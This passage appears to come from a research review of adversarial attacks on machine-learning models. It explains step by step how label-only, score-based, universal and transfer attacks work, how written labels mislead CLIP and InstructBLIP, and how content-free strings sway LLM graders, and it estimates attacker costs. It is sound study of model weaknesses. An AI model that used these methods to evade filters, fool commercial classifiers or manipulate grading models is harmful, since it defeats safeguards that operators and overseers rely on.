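The fixed-bonus account is also incomplete, because in many cases the classifier gave the image a wrong label that was not the written word. Eight yellow words may hide or clutter the object, and the researchers leave open whether such errors come from the text's meaning or its appearance.

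Wang, Zhao and Larson also tested InstructBLIP, a larger model that answers questions about images. They asked it to choose between the correct label and the one written on the image, which appeared once, in white space at the top. Random words lowered accuracy from 62% to 49%, and words chosen by similarity lowered it from 63% to 39%. The paper also reports the second result as a targeted success rate of 61%, but that figure includes images the model would have got wrong without the text, so the 24-point drop is a better measure of the attack.

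### From accidental errors to attacks

Triggers and written labels both exploit shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on standard test data but fail when conditions change. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) gives the examples of a classifier that recognizes waterbirds by the water behind them and models that predicted pneumonia from hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of from signs of the disease. Shortcuts also occur outside images and text. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that identify the app behind encrypted network traffic from timestamps, and stop working when the timestamps are random or absent.

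A shortcut causes accidental errors when the cue and the class no longer go together, as when a waterbird stands on land or an X-ray comes from another hospital. An attacker can separate them on purpose. Suppose a classifier looks only at the background, and 95% of waterbirds in ordinary photographs are near water. It will miss the other 5%, but someone who pastes a water background behind every land bird can make it misclassify all the land birds. A low error rate on ordinary photographs is therefore little indication of how much damage an attacker could do.

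An attacker also needs to control the cue, which anyone can do with a note on an apple but few people can do with the metal token in a hospital's X-rays. The timestamp example suggests that removing a cue may work as well as adding one, because a sender who disables timestamps removes the information the classifier relies on.

Some cues that an attacker can use have no obvious connection to the class. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) points out that captions on the web often describe what is present in a picture rather than what is important, so models learn accidental associations. The researchers searched collections of images and captions for these associations and found that logos, and words that don't name any of the classes, can also mislead CLIP and similar models. This is similar to finding "tv" in the word statistics of SNLI, but with images.

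The same reliance might produce both kinds of error in a medical model. Hufe and colleagues tested WhyLesionCLIP, a model built on CLIP that helps to detect skin cancer. Adding misleading text to photographs of skin lesions reduced its accuracy by up to 22%. Suppressing the parts of the model that respond to text, a defence covered in a later section, recovered much of the lost accuracy and improved accuracy on unaltered photographs in three of four datasets. The model's sensitivity to text may therefore have caused some accidental errors without any attack. Hufe and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and suppressing those parts could have helped for another reason.

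### Attacks without a norm budget

Words and labels are visible, which is their most obvious difference from small perturbations. If a label covers 5% of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and changes each value there by 100 units, the Euclidean length of the change is about 8,700. That is more than four times the limit of 2,000 used for the first universal perturbations, and the change to each value is ten times their per-pixel limit. Text has no natural unit for measuring the size of an added word.

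Without a norm budget, the attacker or researcher also needs another way to establish that the correct answer stays the same. An apple with a note on it is still an apple, but a sentence may no longer mean the same thing after someone puts "no" in front of it, and a review may no longer be positive after an opening insult. Success rates for visible signals therefore depend on a judgement about meaning, which is rarely needed when a perturbation changes each pixel by a few units.

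Anyone who knows what the classifier is for could guess some of these signals, such as "bad bad bad" or the note on the apple, without any calculation. A signal can also work without any relevant meaning. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found in *AdvJudge-Zero* that content-free strings can sway language models used as graders.

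## The access, data and queries an attacker needs

Someone who sticks a misleading label on an apple needs no access to the classifier. Computing a perturbation usually requires either the model's parameters or permission to submit inputs, called queries, and read the answers. It often requires some sample images too. Commercial services charge for queries, limit their rate and may notice a stream of similar ones, so an attacker has good reason to use few.

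### From labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing by slightly changing a correctly classified image, because the label usually stays the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this problem by starting on the wrong side of the decision boundary and working back. Their Boundary Attack has four steps:

1. Start from an image that the classifier already labels as the attacker wants. Random noise will do for an untargeted attack, and any picture of the target class for a targeted one.
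2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back, and repeat.

The image gradually moves along the boundary towards the original. Where the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

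On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations were only about 15% longer than DeepFool's, judging by the median squared distances. But the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. Brendel and colleagues point out that far fewer queries are enough if the perturbation only has to be hard to see. They also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise.

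The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails, although a failed step also carries information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the failures too. It first finds a point almost on the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the original image and a misclassified one. From there it tries many tiny random steps u₁, …, u_B and computes

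estimated direction = (1/B) Σ φᵢuᵢ,

where φᵢ is +1 if step i gives a wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. The attack moves in this direction, halving the move until the label is wrong, and then returns to the boundary.

The earlier two-coordinate classifier, with score x₁x₂, shows why the average works. At the boundary point (0, 0.5), a tiny step produces the wrong label if it goes left. Suppose the attacker tries steps in the directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The signs are −1, +1, +1 and −1, with +1 marking a wrong label. Multiplying each direction by its sign and averaging the results gives (−0.7, −0.1). With four labels, the attacker has found a direction about 8 degrees from straight left, the direction in which the score falls fastest.

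Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median length of the perturbations, converted to pixel values from 0 to 255. For comparison, the first universal perturbations had a length of 2,000.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
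| 1,000 | 9,400 | 2,490 | 22,300 | 18,400 |
| 5,000 | 8,150 | 590 | 21,100 | 9,900 |
| 20,000 | 690 | 210 | 10,400 | 2,800 |

A few thousand queries are therefore enough for a small untargeted perturbation, but a targeted perturbation is still fairly large after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 5,000 queries take under three minutes and 1.2 million take eleven hours.

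Prior knowledge about images can further reduce the number of queries needed. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) replaced the Boundary Attack's random sideways steps with Perlin noise, the smooth texture that Co and colleagues used for universal patterns. After 1,000 queries, this cut the median length of targeted perturbations by 25%. Also guiding the steps with another model's gradients brought the total reduction to 53%. They also produced convincing targeted examples for Google's service with a few hundred queries. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Brunner (2022) extended these tests to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, and made pedestrians disappear from the services' results.

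### From scores

Scores make the search much easier, because the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) works without estimating the gradient. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by the full ε. It then picks a square at random and shifts each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. It keeps the change if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score narrows. The squares start at about 50 pixels a side and shrink over time.

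With a budget of about 13 units per pixel, these were the results on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, but so few attacks failed that this hardly changes them. The figures date from 2019, when the closest competitor needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average.

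Changing pixels in solid squares accounts for much of the reduction in queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels in scattered positions, with independent signs, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They attribute this to the small square filters in the first layer of these networks, because a solid square completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area.

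A median of one query on VGG-16 means that the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the images. So on this network, the best single-input attack of its time often succeeded with a pattern that didn't depend on the input, although the attack drew new stripes for each image.

### Universal perturbations with less data

Most methods for universal perturbations use the model's gradients and images from its training set. An attacker may have the model but not the images, as when a company publishes a network without its data. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the missing images can be replaced with unrelated photographs, such as those in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

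Other methods use no photographs. One adjusts the perturbation until it strongly activates every layer of the network, which disrupts the features that later layers depend on. Another starts from noise and changes it until the network is confident that it sees a given class. It then uses these "class impressions" in place of real images. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists the fooling rates with changes of at most 10 units per pixel:

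| What the search used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 88.9% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| COCO photographs | 76.8% | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| Artificial jigsaw images | 87.6% | 89.5% | 65.4% |
| Class impressions | 75.3% | 71.6% | 60.7% |
| No images, only activations | 71.4% | 63.1% | 37.3% |

Replacing ImageNet with COCO lowered the fooling rate by 2 to 12 points. This overstates the effect of changing datasets, because the COCO perturbations were designed to produce particular labels, while the ImageNet ones could cause any error. Using no photographs usually lowers the rate further, by an amount that varies greatly between networks. A few real images may be better than none. The survey reports fooling rates above 60% from only 64 images for one method, which analyses how a layer responds to small changes, although the survey's own table gives 52% for VGG-16.

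All of these methods still need the model's parameters. An attacker who has only labels can also build a universal perturbation, as *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* showed in 2018. *Decision-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) does this by measuring accuracy on a batch of images. A small change to the perturbation rarely changes a single image's label, but it does change the share of correct labels in a batch. If 60 of 100 images keep their correct labels after a random step in one direction, and 64 do after the opposite step, the first direction is probably better for the attacker.

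On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues' perturbation succeeded on 85.88% of images with ResNet-18 and 63.53% with VGG-19. An earlier label-only method, from *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), reached 85.10% and 59.60% in the same tests but took about four times as long. Both methods need many queries. Yu and colleagues appear to have used about 156,000 updates, each querying a batch twice, which would be about 31 million queries at 100 images per batch.

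### Noise patterns that need few queries or none

Procedural noise avoids most of this work because a formula generates the whole pattern from four parameters, so the attacker searches over four numbers instead of 150,528. The strongest Perlin pattern that Co and colleagues found for Inception v3 caused an error rate of 73.2%, compared with 57.7% for the median pattern. A pattern with the same error rate on Inception v3, presumably the same one, caused error rates of 86.7% on VGG-19 and 77.4% on ResNet-50.

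These rates include images that the networks got wrong without any noise. ResNet-50's original error was 25.9%, so the pattern fooled at least (77.4 − 25.9)/74.1, or 69.5%, of the images that the network had classified correctly. The pattern also changed each pixel by up to 16 units, compared with 10 for the perturbations in the previous table. The attacker also has little choice of label. Perlin noise often produces the label "brain coral", but about 80% of the patterns sent no more than a tenth of the images to any one class.

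Co and colleagues also tuned the parameters with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical estimate of how well each setting works, updates it after every query and uses it to choose the next setting. They report that successful attacks on single images took fewer than 10 queries on average, compared with about 1,000 for the best method they knew of.

### The requirements side by side

In the table, a pass is one forward or backward calculation through the network on the attacker's own computer, not a query to someone else's model.

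| Attack | Access to the model | Sample data | Queries to prepare | Work per new input | Must see the input first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, ten-step I-FGSM | Parameters | None | None | Tens of passes | Yes |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | None, or one image of the target class | None | Up to about 1.2 million queries | Yes |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | None, or one image of the target class | None | About 1,000 to 20,000 queries | Yes |
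| Square Attack | Scores | None | None | 31 to 197 queries on average | Yes |
| Universal perturbation, from gradients | Parameters | Training images, unrelated images or none | None | One addition | No |
| Universal perturbation, from labels | Labels | Labelled images | Probably millions | One addition | No |
| Procedural noise, drawn at random | None | None | None | One addition | No |
| Procedural noise, best of 1,000 | Labels | Labelled images | 1,000 per sample image | One addition | No |
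| Trigger words, from gradients | Parameters | Sample texts | None | Inserting the words | No |
| Written label | None | None | None | Attaching the label | No |

### When the universal attack is cheaper

Suppose a single-input attack costs q queries each time and a universal perturbation costs Q queries once. For N inputs, the totals are Nq and Q, so the universal perturbation is cheaper when N > Q/q. It also fails more often, so a fairer comparison looks at the cost per success. If the single-input attack succeeds on a share s₁ of inputs and the universal one on a share s₂, the break-even point becomes

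N = (Q/q) × (s₁/s₂).

For attackers who rely on queries, Q is 5 million in Co and colleagues' experiment, which tested 1,000 Perlin patterns on 5,000 images, and s₂ is at least 69.5% on ResNet-50. For attackers with the parameters, the COCO perturbations took 1,000 steps of 32 images. At one forward and one backward pass per image, Q is 64,000 passes, and s₂ is 79.9% on ResNet-152. All the single-input figures are for ResNet-50.

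| Single-input attack | Cost per input (q) | Success (s₁) | Q/q | Break-even, corrected for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 queries | About 100% | 4 | 6 inputs |
| HopSkipJump, up to 16 units per pixel | 1,000 queries | About 50% | 5,000 | 3,600 inputs |
| Square Attack, up to 13 units per pixel | 73 queries | About 100% | 68,000 | 99,000 inputs |
| DeepFool | 44 passes | About 100% | 1,500 | 1,800 inputs |
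| Ten-step I-FGSM, up to 16 units per pixel | 20 passes | 99.6% | 3,200 | 4,000 inputs |

The size of the perturbation matters far more here than the success rate. The Boundary Attack uses its 1.2 million queries to get close to the shortest possible perturbation, so comparing it with universal noise of 16 units per pixel exaggerates the universal attack's advantage. Against HopSkipJump, which also uses only labels and whose row allows the same 16 units, the break-even point rises from 6 inputs to 3,600. DeepFool's perturbations are also much smaller than universal ones, and an attacker who doesn't need them that small can use fewer passes with I-FGSM.

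Q is much less certain than the other numbers, because comparing noise patterns doesn't require 5,000 images. With 100 images, the measured error rate of each pattern would typically be off by about four percentage points, which is accurate enough to find a good pattern, though not necessarily the best. Q would then fall to 100,000, and the break-even point would be about 70 inputs against HopSkipJump and 2,000 against Square Attack. An attacker who can accept more failures could instead draw a pattern at random, which needs no queries and so saves queries from the first input.

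The calculation counts every success equally. This may suit a spammer with thousands of images to get past a filter, but not someone who needs one particular photograph to pass. A universal perturbation that takes little effort per image on average is no use to that person if it fails on the photograph.

### Inputs that don't exist yet

Sometimes time is the deciding factor, because the attacker has to act before the input is available. A perturbation for a sentence of live speech would have to start playing before the speaker had finished. Live video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and DeepFool, at its original speed of 800 milliseconds per image, would take 24 frames to perturb one. Faster hardware has surely narrowed this gap for gradient attacks, but an attacker who can send 1,800 requests a minute gets only one query per frame.

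An attacker with a universal perturbation has already done the slow computation, which let Akhtar and colleagues disguise a coffee mug in live video. The survey by Zhang and colleagues also describes universal attacks on video classifiers, including one that appends a few dummy frames to any clip. It covers universal attacks on systems that recognize speakers by their voices as well. Sound distorts as it crosses a room, and simulating this distortion while computing the signal made one speaker-recognition attack significantly more effective.

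Similarly, an attacker who attaches a label to a physical object can't adjust it for each photograph, so the same label has to work from different angles and in different light. A faint pixel pattern may not survive printing and photographing, but large writing usually stays legible.

Lack of time rules out input-specific attacks only when the attacker can't predict the input. An attacker can spend hours perturbing a photograph before uploading it to a website, or a recorded message or advertisement before releasing it.

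## Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

An attacker who has neither a target model's parameters nor permission to query it can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls. The attacker computes a perturbation on the surrogate, adds it to an input and submits the result to the target. The attack works if the target also misclassifies the altered input.

Success on a new model is different from success on a new input. A universal perturbation works on new images by definition, but it may fail on every network except the one it was computed for. Many networks may be fooled by a perturbation computed for a single photograph, even though it is of little use on other photographs. The terminology tends to blur this distinction. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses "universality" for perturbations that depend on the image but work on several models, while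 *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* calls its fixed patterns "doubly universal" because they work on both new images and new networks.

Transfer also depends on whether the attacker wants a particular label. Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate to compute a perturbation that should change a photograph's label from "dog" to "sea lion". The target model scores the original photograph 10 for "dog", 6 for "seal" and 5 for "sea lion". The perturbation changes these scores by −4, +3 and +2, to 6, 9 and 7. The target model now labels the photograph "seal", so the perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

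### Input-specific perturbations that overfit the surrogate

The earlier comparison of FGSM and I-FGSM on ResNet-50 came from a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026. The benchmark mainly tested how well attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to other networks, with the same 1,000 images and budget of 16 units per pixel. The untargeted attacks normally took ten steps. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

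| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Variance tuning (averages nearby gradients) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| MEF (seeks flat regions of high loss) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
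| DIM (random resizing and padding) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| OPS (many transformations and random perturbations) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

I-FGSM is almost perfect on the surrogate but does worse than a single FGSM step on every other network in the table. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting. With many small steps, the perturbation can fit details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share. The rates count all wrong answers, so some of the 7.5% for ViT may be images that it gets wrong without any attack.

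Momentum reduces the overfitting by carrying earlier gradients forward:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁.

The attack then steps along the signs of gₜ₊₁. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, −1 and 3 over three steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2 and 5, so the pixel moves up every time. A direction that persists over several steps is less likely to come from a peculiarity of the surrogate at one point.

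Other methods average gradients from several points near the current image, which helps the attack find regions where the loss is high and fairly flat. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 10 on the surrogate that drops to 1 after a slight change to the image. A second gives a loss of 6 that stays above 5 at all nearby points. If another network has a similar but slightly shifted loss surface, the second perturbation is more likely to work on it. MEF searches explicitly for such regions, and it transferred best among the attacks that only change how the gradient is computed or used.

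Transforming the image before computing the gradient works in a similar way. DIM resizes the image by a random amount and pads it, so the perturbation can't depend on how the surrogate responds to exact pixel positions. Newer attacks combine many transformations and average the resulting gradients. One of them, OPS, used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate and fooled each of the seven unseen standard networks on more than 90% of images.

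An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. Combining four convolutional networks raised the momentum attack's success from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. MBA, which draws many variants of a network by varying its parameters, reached 53.7% on ViT and 82.1% on Swin. The four convolutional networks in this test were surrogates, so only the results on transformers measure transfer to unseen standard models. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) used four transformers as surrogates, with the same pixel budget and number of steps, and fooled convolutional networks 88.3% of the time on average.

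These techniques can be combined, so Wang and colleagues caution against ranking one category above another. They also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones, and they attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Many of the best methods compute several gradients at every step, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation.

### Getting a chosen label on another model

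Targeted transfer is much harder, even though Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for it. The best method, L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images with VGG-16 and 41.5% with ViT. OPS, the best untargeted method, reached only 19.7% and 13.0%. An attack can therefore be very good at making an unfamiliar network misclassify images without controlling which label the network assigns.

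Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for targeted transfer generally do better than adapted untargeted ones. L2T, originally an untargeted method, is a large exception in their results. Everywhere Attack, the best of the image-transforming methods designed for targeted transfer, reached 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT.

Using several surrogates doesn't reliably make attacks transfer. In the targeted tests, a plain ensemble attack produced the chosen label for at most 0.9% of images on any of the four transformers, and the more elaborate MBA reached 14.8% on ViT.

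### Why a perturbation works on a different network

Part of the explanation is how well the two models' gradients agree. A small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by roughly δ·∇L′, where ∇L′ is the target's own gradient. If δ has length t and points along the surrogate's gradient, the change is

t‖∇L′‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. The perturbation is most effective when the gradients point the same way and has no first-order effect when they are at right angles.

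Even slight agreement between the surrogate's gradient and the target's helps a perturbation transfer. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine between a gradient and a random direction is typically about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05 between the two models' gradients would make the surrogate's gradient about 20 times as effective as random noise. If the target's boundary is flat, a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient has to be 20 times (1/0.05) as long as the shortest one that works. For CaffeNet, whose shortest perturbations are roughly 135 long, the required length is about 2,700. Changing every pixel value by 16 units gives a length of about 6,200, which is more than enough. A generous pixel budget can make up for poor agreement between models, so transfer rates at different budgets are hard to compare.

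Gradients are more likely to agree when models have learned similar features. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks trained well on the same data learn similar representations of it even if their parameters differ, especially if their architectures are similar. The paper calls this a lemma but argues for it informally. The claim fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that a new network can learn useful features from another network's perturbations.

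Perturbations may transfer poorly between models with similar components if the models perform different tasks. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP and DenseCLIP, a model that adapts CLIP to locating objects. Both models used a ResNet-50 to process images. Input-specific perturbations made on CLIP, limited to 8 units per pixel, succeeded 99.8% of the time against its matching of images to captions, but only 15.8% of the time against DenseCLIP's object detection. Perturbations made on DenseCLIP under the same limit succeeded 100% of the time on that model and 9.0% of the time on CLIP. The gradients for the two tasks often pointed in different directions.

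Attacking the models one after the other worked much better than optimizing for both at once. Using 6 of the 8 units on DenseCLIP and the other 2 on CLIP gave success rates of 78.8% on DenseCLIP and 99.5% on CLIP. Joint optimization gave 100% on DenseCLIP but only 15.7% on CLIP, because the detection gradients dominated.

### Universal perturbations on other networks

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* also reports how well the pattern made using each network worked on the other five. Each pattern changed pixels by at most 10 units. The table's rows show the network used to make the pattern, and its columns show the network attacked.

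| Made on | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| VGG-19 | 58.0% | 77.8% | 73.5% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
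| VGG-F | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

The VGG-19 pattern changed more than 53% of the labels on every other network, while the GoogLeNet pattern changed less than 47% on each. A pattern's fooling rate on its own network is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. VGG-F's pattern had the highest fooling rate on its own network but averaged only 50.4% on the other five, compared with 62.4% for VGG-16's pattern. Transfer between two networks can also be stronger in one direction. VGG-16's pattern changed 63.4% of VGG-F's labels, but VGG-F's pattern changed 42.1% of VGG-16's.

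Later patterns transfer better between convolutional networks. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports a fixed pattern that averaged 81.53% on the networks not used to make it. Transfer was again weaker with transformers in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which designed patterns to survive changes such as rotation. These patterns succeeded at least 65% of the time when transferred among several Inception and MobileNet networks, but the minimum fell to 32% when a vision transformer was the surrogate or the target.

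These rates are not directly comparable with those in the 2026 benchmark because the 2016 experiment allowed changes of up to 10 units per pixel instead of 16, included no transformers, and counted changed labels instead of wrong answers.

Models like CLIP give attackers a more general surrogate because they can score an image against any written label. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern that would work on new images, datasets, models and tasks. They used up to 64 versions of CLIP's image network as surrogates and allowed the pattern to change each pixel by at most 12 units. Computing gradients for all 64 at every step would take too much computation, so when they used the full pool they chose 16 networks per step. They favoured networks that the current pattern was failing to fool and gave a bonus to those they had rarely chosen.

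The attack transferred better as the pool of surrogate networks grew from 16 to 32 to 64. Huang and colleagues report that the selection rule wasn't the main reason for the attack's success, which suggests that the range of surrogates mattered more. The resulting patterns affected image classification and search, as well as larger models that caption images or answer questions about them.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, needed only one public CLIP model to make a targeted universal pattern. They knew the target's class names but had neither its training data nor a copy of the model. For each public image x, they compared two changes in CLIP's representations:

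E_I(x + v) − E_I(x) and E_T(target label) − E_T(original label).

E_I and E_T are CLIP's representations of images and text. The search adjusts v until adding it to images moves their representations in the direction from the original label to the target label. Subtracting the original image and label helps remove biases that come from the public dataset. The search also applies random changes of scale, rotation and position to reduce overfitting to CLIP.

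In tests on 85 models, the highest reported targeted success rates were 85.1% on ImageNet and 99.4% on CIFAR-10. These results show that a fixed pattern can transfer even when the attacker wants a particular label. The patterns also affected commercial image-search services, with success rates of up to 84%.

### Without shared data or labels

Most transfer experiments use surrogates and targets trained on the same dataset with the same classes, but a real attacker may not know the target's dataset or classes. To measure how much this overlap helps the attack, Jalwana and colleagues collected about 2 million photographs from the web and trained surrogates on parts of the collection. They then trained generators to make universal perturbations against these surrogates and tested the perturbations on ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2 models trained on ImageNet.

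The targets' accuracy fell by an average of 20.5 to 61.0 points. When the surrogates and targets shared their training data and all 1,000 classes, it fell by an average of 57.8 to 71.9 points. These ranges exaggerate the benefit of sharing, because the 20.5-point fall comes from a single surrogate that distinguished only two classes. The table compares the same combinations of surrogate architectures.

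| Surrogate architectures | Web data, 2 classes | Web data, 14 classes | Web data, 25 classes | Shared data and classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | Not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | Not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

With 25 classes, the surrogates trained on web data came within 4 to 14 points of those that shared everything with the target. More classes usually helped, probably because the surrogates had to learn more detailed features to tell the classes apart. The last row is an exception.

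This setting still involved some shared information. Fifteen of the 25 classes also existed in ImageNet, and some surrogates belonged to the same architectural families as the targets. The researchers used only six classes to train the generators and evaluate transfer. The results may therefore not hold for all 1,000 classes, but they are good evidence that an attacker can do considerable damage without the original training set.

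A separate comparison with two-class surrogates tested whether training for one pattern or many works better. One version of the generator always received the same noise and learned a single pattern. The other received random noise and learned to produce many, each of which could be added to any image. With the larger generator, the single pattern lowered accuracy by 10.66 points and the varied patterns by 13.88. With the smaller generator, the drops were 14.33 and 20.51 points. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a single pattern overfits the surrogate, much as I-FGSM does, while learning many patterns pushes the generator toward weaknesses that other models share.

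### Triggers and written labels

Trigger words can transfer almost perfectly when models have learned the same association from the same dataset. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on two SNLI models and held out a third, which represented words differently. Adding "nobody" lowered the held-out model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. The five best words lowered its accuracy by an average of 90.25 points, slightly more than they did for either model used in the search.

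The training data can explain this transfer even if the models' parameters are not similar. In SNLI, "nobody" is strongly associated with the contradiction label, so any model trained on the dataset can reduce its loss by favouring that label when the word appears. Different architectures may represent the association differently, but an attacker can exploit it in all of them by adding "nobody" to other sentences.

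Models can still weight the association differently. On neutral pairs, adding "nobody" reduced accuracy to 0.53% and 8.45% on the two models used in the search and to 13.61% on the held-out one. The held-out model had the same basic architecture as one of the others, so the test doesn't separate the influence of the training data from that of the architecture. Wallace and colleagues point out that all their models for a given task shared training data, and they suggest testing triggers across datasets.

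Transfer varied much more among models that answer questions about a paragraph. The table shows how often each model selected the attacker's answer when the attack was found by searching on one model, BiDAF.

| Question | BiDAF (used in the search) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
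| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

Searching for triggers on two copies of BiDAF with different random starting parameters often improved transfer. It raised the success of the "where" trigger on the ELMo version from 5.9% to 30.7%, though it lowered that of the "when" trigger from 31.4% to 24.8%. Removing some words from the "where" trigger raised its success on the ELMo version further, to 51.3%, but the researchers had to query that model to learn which words to remove. These triggers evidently contain parts that suit only BiDAF, which is consistent with the earlier finding that word statistics alone couldn't reproduce them.

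An attacker who uses written labels doesn't need a surrogate model, because they can choose a word by its meaning. Training on captioned photographs rewards other models, as it does CLIP, for reading written names, and models that reuse CLIP's image network may inherit its response to writing. Wang, Zhao and Larson used CLIP to choose words, and these misled InstructBLIP more than random words did, so both the general weakness and the choice of word transferred. An image classifier that has never learned to connect writing with its classes should be much less likely to make the same mistake.

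### Whether fixed signals transfer better

Researchers disagree about which attacks transfer better, partly because they group attacks differently. *Dual-Flow* (2025) says that attacks not aimed at a specific input transfer better, but it counts generators that produce a different perturbation for each image among those attacks. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) treats fixed patterns separately from generators. It describes the patterns' transfer to other models as limited and says that generators do better.

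*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reported that its generator beat an input-specific attack by an average of 46.6 percentage points on ordinary networks, with the same 1,000 images and a budget of 16 units per pixel. The generator's output depended on the image, so the comparison didn't test fixed patterns. The input-specific attack is also no longer a strong competitor. In the 2026 benchmark, it fooled ViT on 15.3% of images, compared with 90.6% for OPS. Generators don't transfer reliably to transformers either. *NAT* (2025) trained its generators on VGG-16 and fooled seven transformers an average of 25.0% of the time with one attempt per image, and 53.5% with 40 attempts.

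Xu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They discuss both input-specific and universal transfer attacks and report that their fixed pattern outperformed every transfer attack they tested. Their method also introduced a new surrogate, a new loss and random transformations, so the result doesn't show that using the same pattern on every image caused the improvement.

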